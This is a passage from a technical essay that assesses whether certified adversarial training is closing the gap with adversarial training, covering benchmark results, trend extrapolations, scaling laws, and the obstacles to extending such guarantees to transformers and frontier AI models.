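EDAC, a 2023 variant of adversarial training that uses an extra gradient step, beats ordinary PGD training by 6.5 points in CTBench. Most of that lead may reflect a weak baseline, because De Palma's network, trained with ordinary PGD attacks and a different recipe, comes within a point of EDAC. Anyone who used CTBench's PGD network as the reference would wrongly conclude that certified training had already caught up.

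The 2018 result is higher than all the CNN7 figures, although it was measured with a 20-step attack and a stronger one would lower it. It is 15.0 points above IBP's certified accuracy that year, 32.04%. The best certified accuracy has since risen by 8.4 points, to SortNet's 40.39%, so the gap has narrowed only if the best adversarial accuracy is now below about 55%. If we count only the certified accuracy of interval-trained ReLU networks, that threshold is about 51%.

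De Palma and colleagues call the gap "wide", which suggests that the best adversarially trained networks are well above CNN7's level, because few people would call SortNet's distance of about two points wide. Their comparison uses the best results across all networks and training algorithms, including networks that a verifier can't handle. However, "wide" doesn't specify the gap's size or whether it is closing. SortNet's result dates from 2022, so any later improvement in adversarial training widens the gap by the same amount unless certified accuracy also rises. De Palma notes that adding artificially generated training images raises the certified accuracy of networks like SortNet, so extra data can help both certified and adversarial training.

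Larger networks seem to help adversarial training more reliably than certified training. On TinyImageNet, De Palma's adversarially trained PreActResNet18 correctly classifies 39.98% of images under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 36.07% for CNN7. The best retuned MTL-IBP network certifies 30.67%, so the gap between empirical and certified accuracy is 5.4 points with CNN7 and 9.3 with the residual network. The residual network trained for fewer epochs, so its advantage over CNN7 could be larger with equal training.

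At large radii, the adversarial reference can be weak for a different reason. Adversarial training with a single-step attack takes little compute but can suddenly fail, leaving a network that resists the training attack and almost nothing stronger. De Palma and colleagues show that Exp-IBP, tuned for this purpose, can prevent this failure. With shallower networks and longer training, they found that plain IBP resisted attacks better than adversarial training with a 10-step PGD attack at large radii on CIFAR-10. A narrow empirical-certified gap at a large radius can therefore mean that adversarial training performs poorly there.

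### The ceiling on MNIST

On MNIST, certified training has little room left to improve. CTBench tested radii of 0.1 and 0.3. The larger radius allows a change of 76 brightness steps, which is possible only because the digits are nearly black and white.

| MNIST, CTBench | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training (%) | 99.50 | 99.50 |
| Best adversarial accuracy, adversarial training (%) | 98.97 | 95.02 |
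| Best certified accuracy (%) | 98.52 | 93.95 |
| Images that all six certified networks handle | 9,743 | 9,180 |
| Images that none of them handles | 93 | 452 |

At ε = 0.1, the full gap is about one point, so the gap to standard training has practically closed. Mao and colleagues attribute this to CNN7 having enough capacity for the task.

At ε = 0.3, certified accuracy stops near 94% whatever the method. In the original publications, IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than that of TAPS in relative terms. In CTBench, the difference fell to 2.48%. Kaulen and colleagues then retuned four methods and got 94.00% for IBP, 93.73% for MTL-IBP, 93.55% for SABR and 93.25% for CROWN-IBP. They conclude that the benchmark has probably reached a performance barrier and advise caution about any small improvement claimed on it. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, so a longer limit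 might raise these figures slightly.

The image counts support this conclusion. Choosing the best of CTBench's six networks for each MNIST image would raise certified accuracy to only 95.48%, 1.5 points above the best single network. Doing the same for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 would give 76.5%, 12 points above the best single network. No real network could simply combine the six, but the comparison suggests that different methods fail on almost the same MNIST images, while they still fail on different CIFAR-10 images.

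Certified accuracy on MNIST has plateaued with little room left to improve, since retuned IBP certifies only one point less than EDAC achieves under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best interval-trained network is 6.6 points below EDAC and 55 points below standard accuracy, so a lack of room to improve cannot explain the plateau there.

### The case for a closing gap

The claim that the gap is closing is based mainly on the clean-accuracy gap and, at small radii, also on the full gap. Clean accuracy alone is weak evidence, because adversarial training at 2/255 keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy of standard training but yields almost no certificates. A fairer test is whether clean accuracy has risen while certified accuracy stayed the same.

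The gap has narrowed at both radii. At 8/255, the 2021 IBP recipe and CC-Dist both certify about 35% of images, but CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 6.2 points higher. At 2/255, one of the retuned CROWN-IBP networks certifies 54.13%, about the same as the original in 2019, but its clean accuracy is 79.49% instead of 71.52%. The improvement at 2/255 came from tuning an existing method, so better tuning, as well as new losses, has reduced the clean accuracy lost to certified training.

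TinyImageNet provides the strongest evidence that certified training is catching up, because both gaps shrank substantially and the hybrid losses kept their lead after retuning. CC-Dist's gains there also held up over repeated training runs. However, the standard network used for comparison has only 48% accuracy, so a clean-accuracy gap of 4.1 points is not much reassurance to someone who could use a better classifier.

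### The case for a plateau

The claim of a plateau relies on the full gap at 8/255, which has stayed at about 56 points for interval-trained networks since 2021. The slower pace at 2/255 and the share of past gains that came from tuning also suggest a plateau. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers now focus on larger radii. The MNIST results are weaker evidence than they seem, because there is almost no room left for improvement on that dataset.

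This case is convincing for ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. Three kinds of hybrid loss, two forms of distillation and thorough retuning have all ended at about 35% certified accuracy, and differences of half a point are within the noise. The case is less convincing for certified training in general, because SortNet's certified accuracy is about five points higher at the same radius and almost all the evidence at this difficulty comes from one dataset of small images.

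The full gap at 8/255 is also a harsh measure of certified training, because even a perfect verifier would leave nearly nine tenths of it. Closing that part would require more robust networks, which adversarial training has not produced with CNN7 either.

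## How far the trend can be extrapolated to frontier models

The trend in certified accuracy can be extrapolated forward in time on the same benchmark, or up in scale from small image classifiers to frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems of the day. Forecasts over time depend mostly on the starting point chosen for the trend line. There is very little data for extrapolating to larger models, because no published series of interval-trained networks seems to extend from the size of CNN7 to anywhere near the size of a frontier model.

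### Fifty years at the current pace

Between SABR in 2022 and the first CC-Dist run in 2026, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose by 0.53 points a year, to 64.60%. The standard CNN7's clean accuracy is 91.27%, which is 26.67 points higher. At this pace, certified accuracy would take about 50 years to reach it.

This forecast is worth very little. The next table keeps the end point and changes only the start.

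| Starting point | Certified accuracy (%) | Points a year | Years to 91.27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 50.02 | 2.0 | 13 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019, as published | 53.97 | 1.6 | 17 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019, complete verifier | 58.19 | 1.0 | 28 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019, retuned | 60.94 | 0.55 | 49 |
| SABR, 2022, as published | 62.84 | 0.53 | 50 |
| SABR, 2022, retuned | 64.49 | 0.03 | 800 |

Three rows cover the same method from the same year, but their estimates range from 17 to 49 years. A slope fitted to published figures therefore partly reflects old verifiers and poor tuning. The retuned rows, which use networks from Kaulen and colleagues, have the opposite bias because they compare a carefully retuned old method with CC-Dist, which nobody has retuned to the same extent.

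The estimate also depends on which result is used as the end point. The 50 years becomes 56 if CC-Dist's six-run average replaces its first run, and 43 if AD-CERT is used instead. At 8/255, CC-Dist's first run gives almost 500 years, but its six-run average is slightly below SABR's 2022 figure, so extrapolating from it never closes the gap.

### A ceiling instead of a line

Certified accuracy also cannot keep rising in a straight line. If the 50-year forecast were continued for another 17 years, it would pass 100%, and it would reach the limits set by adversarial and clean accuracy long before then. The first CC-Dist network has an adversarial accuracy of 70.71%, so even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that. Certified accuracy can reach the forecast 91% only if clean and adversarial accuracy also rise to at least 91%.

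A curve that flattens towards a ceiling C is more plausible:

$$c(t) = C - (C - c_0)\,e^{-kt}$$

c₀ is today's certified accuracy, t is the time in years and k sets how fast the remaining distance to C shrinks. C could be 73.26%, the adversarial accuracy of De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7, or the standard network's 91.27%. The SABR and CC-Dist results determine k in either case, so both curves below pass through the same two points as the straight line.

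| Shape of the forecast | After 10 years (%) | After 50 years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 70 | 91 |
| Ceiling at 91.27% | 69 | 81 |
| Ceiling at 73.26% | 68 | 73 |

After ten years the three forecasts are still within two points of each other, and single training runs vary by a few tenths of a point. We therefore can't determine from the data so far which ceiling applies, although the long-run forecast depends almost entirely on it.

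The ceiling could rise, because the 73.26% figure comes from one small network trained on 50,000 images, and adversarial training has since been done at much larger scales.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from image generators. For perfect artificial images, their formula is

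$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces E. When the images are imperfect, B and E depend on their quality, so poor images can limit the result even when the supply is unlimited.

Their best network trained on 300 million different artificial images, used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips then available running for roughly 3,000 years. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps standard training (*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial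 Robustness*, 2023).

The gap between empirical and certified accuracy at 8/255 has widened since 2018, when the best networks of each kind were 15 points apart. The 74% empirical result is 34 points above SortNet's certified accuracy and 38 above AD-CERT's.

Much of that difference comes from resources. The interval-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the record mostly have about 17 million parameters and train on the 50,000 original images, while Bartoldson's best network trained on 6,000 times as many different images. This raises the question of what certified training would achieve with the same resources.

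### More data for certified training

Generated images help some certified networks. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained SortNet on 30% real and 70% generated CIFAR-10 images. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 40.39% in the original SortNet paper to 41.78%.

Adding more than one million generated images made almost no further difference. The best SortNet version reached a certified accuracy of 36.50% with real images only, 41.76% with one million generated images added, 41.52% with five million and 41.78% with ten million. A related design, the ℓ∞-dist net, did best with one million. Altstidl and colleagues think the extra images act as a regularizer, which stops the network from memorising its training set. This fits the results, since the gain was largest for a SortNet trained without dropout,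 the usual safeguard against memorising.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained networks, is more optimistic. It cites a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If those are percentage points, going from one million to ten million images should have added about 17 at that rate, but for SortNet it added 0.02. Both results can be right if the benefit fades once the training set is large enough, or if it depends strongly on the network's design. Brau and colleagues doubt that more data will help indefinitely.

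None of these experiments used interval bounds. Generated images might help a CNN7 trained with a hybrid loss more or less than they helped SortNet, and I would not guess which from those results.

### Larger certified networks

Mao and colleagues came closest to testing interval training across a range of model sizes when they varied the width of CNN7 on TinyImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

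| Training | Half width | Standard | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 18.76 | 19.46 | 19.92 |
| SABR | 20.54 | 21.21 | 21.36 |

Both methods gain from width, but less from the second doubling than from the first. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, doubling the width added 0.3 points for IBP, 0.4 for SABR and 1.2 for IBP-R. Mao and colleagues point out that gains of this size match several years of progress in training methods on MNIST, though the comparison also reflects how small that progress was. Three sizes are too few to fit a scaling law. The longer series, up to 16 times the standard width, measured only how well the networks fitted their training images.

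Lipschitz networks have a much better series. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained certified networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their design uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect values without changing distances. Between these, it shifts some values to neighbouring positions in the image and replaces some with their absolute values, neither of which can increase a distance. A change in the input therefore cannot grow on its way to the output, however many blocks the network has.

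As with SortNet, the certificate depends only on the margin. An image with margin M is robust to every change of ℓ2 size below M/√2, so a margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.21. Earlier networks of this kind recomputed their orthogonal matrices from other parameters at every training step, which took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead move each matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, using a short approximation that is accurate when the steps are small.

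Their size series used 400 of ImageNet's classes, 32 blocks and an ℓ2 radius of 1. I calculated the second parameter count from the width.

| Width | Parameters | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling of the parameters adds 1.6 to 2.0 points to certified accuracy, with no sign of flattening. But doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks at a fixed width left certified accuracy unchanged at about 27%. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%.

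This is the best counterexample to the view that certified training cannot scale, but it has limits. A LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certifies 32.0% of TinyImageNet images at the small ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while an older design with 1.1 billion parameters certifies only 23.2%, so size alone achieves little. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting and counter them by training on generated images.

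The ℓ2 radius also makes the guarantee hard to compare with the other results. Changing all 150,528 values of a full-size ImageNet image by 0.66/255 each gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1. If the network works at that resolution, its certificates at radius 1 therefore cover ℓ∞ attacks only up to 0.66/255, which is below the smallest commonly used radius.

### From CNN7 to a transformer

CNN7 has 17 million parameters, nearly all in the fully connected layer that turns 32,768 values into 512 features. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but Moonshot AI reports one trillion for Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025. That is almost 60,000 times CNN7's count. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), but that is still about 1,900 times CNN7's total.

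Frontier language models differ from certified networks in architecture as well as size. They are transformers with dozens of layers, and interval bounds on an untrained network loosen exponentially with depth. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, says that until very recently bound-based methods were heavily limited in the types of network they could handle.

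The central part of a transformer is attention, which computes each token's output as a weighted average over all tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' own values, and this makes the layer's sensitivity unbounded. Take three tokens with one value each, q, c and −c, and let the weights for the first token be proportional to e^(q·q), e^(q·c) and e^(−q·c). At q = 0 all three weights are equal and the output is 0. If q rises slightly, the weight on c rises and the weight on −c falls, so the output grows at a rate of

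$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2c^2}{3}$$

For c = 3 the rate is 6.3, and for c = 30 it is 600. No single limit holds for every c, so a proof that requires a global limit does not apply.

Layer normalization, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the values 1.001 and 0.999 become 1 and −1. Swapping the two inputs changes each by only 0.002 but changes each output by 2, which is a thousand times as much. This factor grows without limit as the values get closer together, although real implementations cap it at a high level by adding a small constant to the divisor. CNN7's batch normalization doesn't cause this problem, because after training it divides by fixed numbers.

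Interval bounds for both layers are still finite if the inputs stay in a bounded region, but they can be loose. If q lies between −1 and 1, then q·q lies between 0 and 1, but an interval calculation that treats the two factors as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1.

Researchers have built alternatives to standard attention that limit how much the output can change when the input changes. One computes the attention weights from distances between tokens instead of products, but its bound on that change loosens as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these alternatives more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

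*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a 145-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound (an upper limit on its sensitivity to input changes) below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. The constrained model matched the baseline only when its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Its true sensitivity may be far lower, but a certified radius is a margin divided by the bound, so the radius would be effectively zero.

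Randomized smoothing works with any architecture because it treats the model as a black box. But each guarantee requires running the model many times, and covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a full-size ImageNet image would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.

### Verification time at scale

The hybrid methods that gave the best results at small radii depend on complete verification, so verification time is another obstacle to scale. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig et al., October 2026) still tests its new verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. One technique uses expensive bounds only for the wrong classes that cheaper bounds could not rule out. On a small MNIST network, this cut average verification time by up to 86% without losing any certificates.

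An 86% cut in verification time makes the verifier about seven times as fast. In the worst case, each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases to check, so three more would cancel the speedup. Verification is usually much easier than that, since otherwise CNN7 could not be verified, but speedups of this kind are small next to a 60,000-fold difference in size.

Verifying the CC-Dist network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 15 seconds for each image that withstands the attacks. If verification time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a very optimistic assumption, a model with a trillion parameters would take about ten days per input.

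### Interval bounds for text

Researchers have already used bound-based training to defend text classifiers against one narrow kind of attack, word substitution. The attacker tries to change a classifier's answer, such as whether a film review is positive, by replacing any of the words in the text with alternatives from a fixed list, usually near-synonyms. If each of 20 words has four alternatives, there are 5²⁰ possible texts, about 95 trillion. As with images, that is too many to test one at a time.

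*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) names Jia and colleagues (2019) and Huang and colleagues (2019) as forerunners in using interval bound propagation (IBP) against these attacks. The method carries over to text because a network represents each word as a list of numbers. Suppose "good" is (0.8, 0.3) and its permitted substitutes "great" and "fine" are (1.0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4). The smallest box that contains all three runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in the first value and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. IBP can pass one such box per word through the network. The box also contains points like (1.0, 0.4) that belong to no word, so the bounds are loose before the first layer. In 2020, Xu and colleagues applied their automatic linear bounds to the same kind of attack on small classifiers, including a transformer.

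More recent work bounds the network's sensitivity directly. The 2025 method uses growth bound matrices, which limit how much each input value can affect each output, and adds a penalty to the training loss that keeps these limits small. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound how fast this sensitivity itself can change. For a function of one input, the two limits combine into

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \;\le\; g\,|\delta| + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\delta^2$$

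where g bounds the slope at x and h bounds the second derivative. With g = 2, h = 10 and a change of 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.25. Bouri and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 23.4% better than that of earlier methods, with competitive clean accuracy. An "up to" figure is the best case among several datasets and models, so the typical gain is presumably smaller.

Other work certifies robustness to text edits. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that needs a single pass through a text classifier to compute a certified radius, which is the number of insertions, deletions or other edits that cannot change the classifier's answer.

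All of these systems assign one label to a whole text. A language model that writes an answer generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A certificate for the first token covers only that token, and the number of possible continuations to check multiplies with every step.

### The specification problem

A verifier can only prove a property of a network that someone has specified exactly. For images, that property can be that the predicted class stays the same under every perturbation within a given radius.

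Part of the gap between certified accuracy and 100% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 should never close. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered within this radius to fool their best network. In this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label, so human accuracy would level off near 90%. A network certified on all of these images would have to keep the original label even when the altered image no longer fitted it.

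A small edit to a text can change its meaning greatly. Deleting "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" is one edit, and a classifier whose answer stays the same after it may be robust but wrong. Restricting edits to listed near-synonyms avoids the worst cases, but the guarantee then covers only the listed substitutions.

Harmful behaviour in a language model has no agreed formal definition. Whether instructions for handling a chemical are harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next, and none of that is in the text. One could train a second network to score answers for harm, then try to prove that the language model's answers always score below some threshold. But if the second network gave a harmful answer a low score, that answer would be certified as safe.

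A certificate for an image covers only the neighbourhood of that image, but a developer who wants to rule out dangerous answers needs a guarantee for all prompts, most of which are nowhere near any test prompt. Even for images, a certificate on a new input guarantees only that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a provably stable answer can still be wrong, since there is no correct label to check it against when the system is in use.

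### Guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers nevertheless want mathematical guarantees for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes systems with a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI's behaviour is safe according to that model. The verifier would mostly check objects such as a plan or a smaller controller, rather than a whole trained network, so the slow progress of certified training is weaker evidence against the proposal than it may seem.

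Certified training could lend some support to proposals in which a powerful, untrusted AI produces plans for a simple, trusted checker. An adversarially trained CNN7 has a certified accuracy of about 1% at 2/255, while a student network that learned from it with a hybrid loss has 64%. Building a system to be verifiable works far better than trying to verify it afterwards. The certificates also don't require trust in the training method, because the verifier examines only the finished network. The proposals rely on the same division of labour.

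The results so far are less encouraging for any version in which the world model is itself a large neural network. The verifier would need bounds on that network's outputs, so it would run into the same loose intervals and unstable units. The world model would also have to be accurate enough for the proof to matter.

Critics consider that last point central. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that strong proofs about how AI systems behave are possible only for rough models of the physical world, not for the world itself. The 10% of attacked images that no longer fit their label are a small example of this mismatch between model and reality, in a setting far simpler than the physical world.

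Critics can also point to flaws in the software that produces the certificates. A proof about a network usually treats its values as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust within a radius where the network was easy to fool. One common way to estimate a layer's sensitivity starts too low and rises toward the true value, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Tobler's team responded with a formally verified certifier, so such flaws are as much an argument for more verification as against it.

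This record does not prove that guarantees for large models are impossible. The plateau at 8/255 concerns interval-trained ReLU networks, SortNet already exceeds it, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy was still rising at two billion parameters. The most encouraging result for proponents is a modest one, on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where certified accuracy is within about a point of standard accuracy. This suggests looking for guarantees first in small components with a narrow task and a requirement that can be written down exactly.
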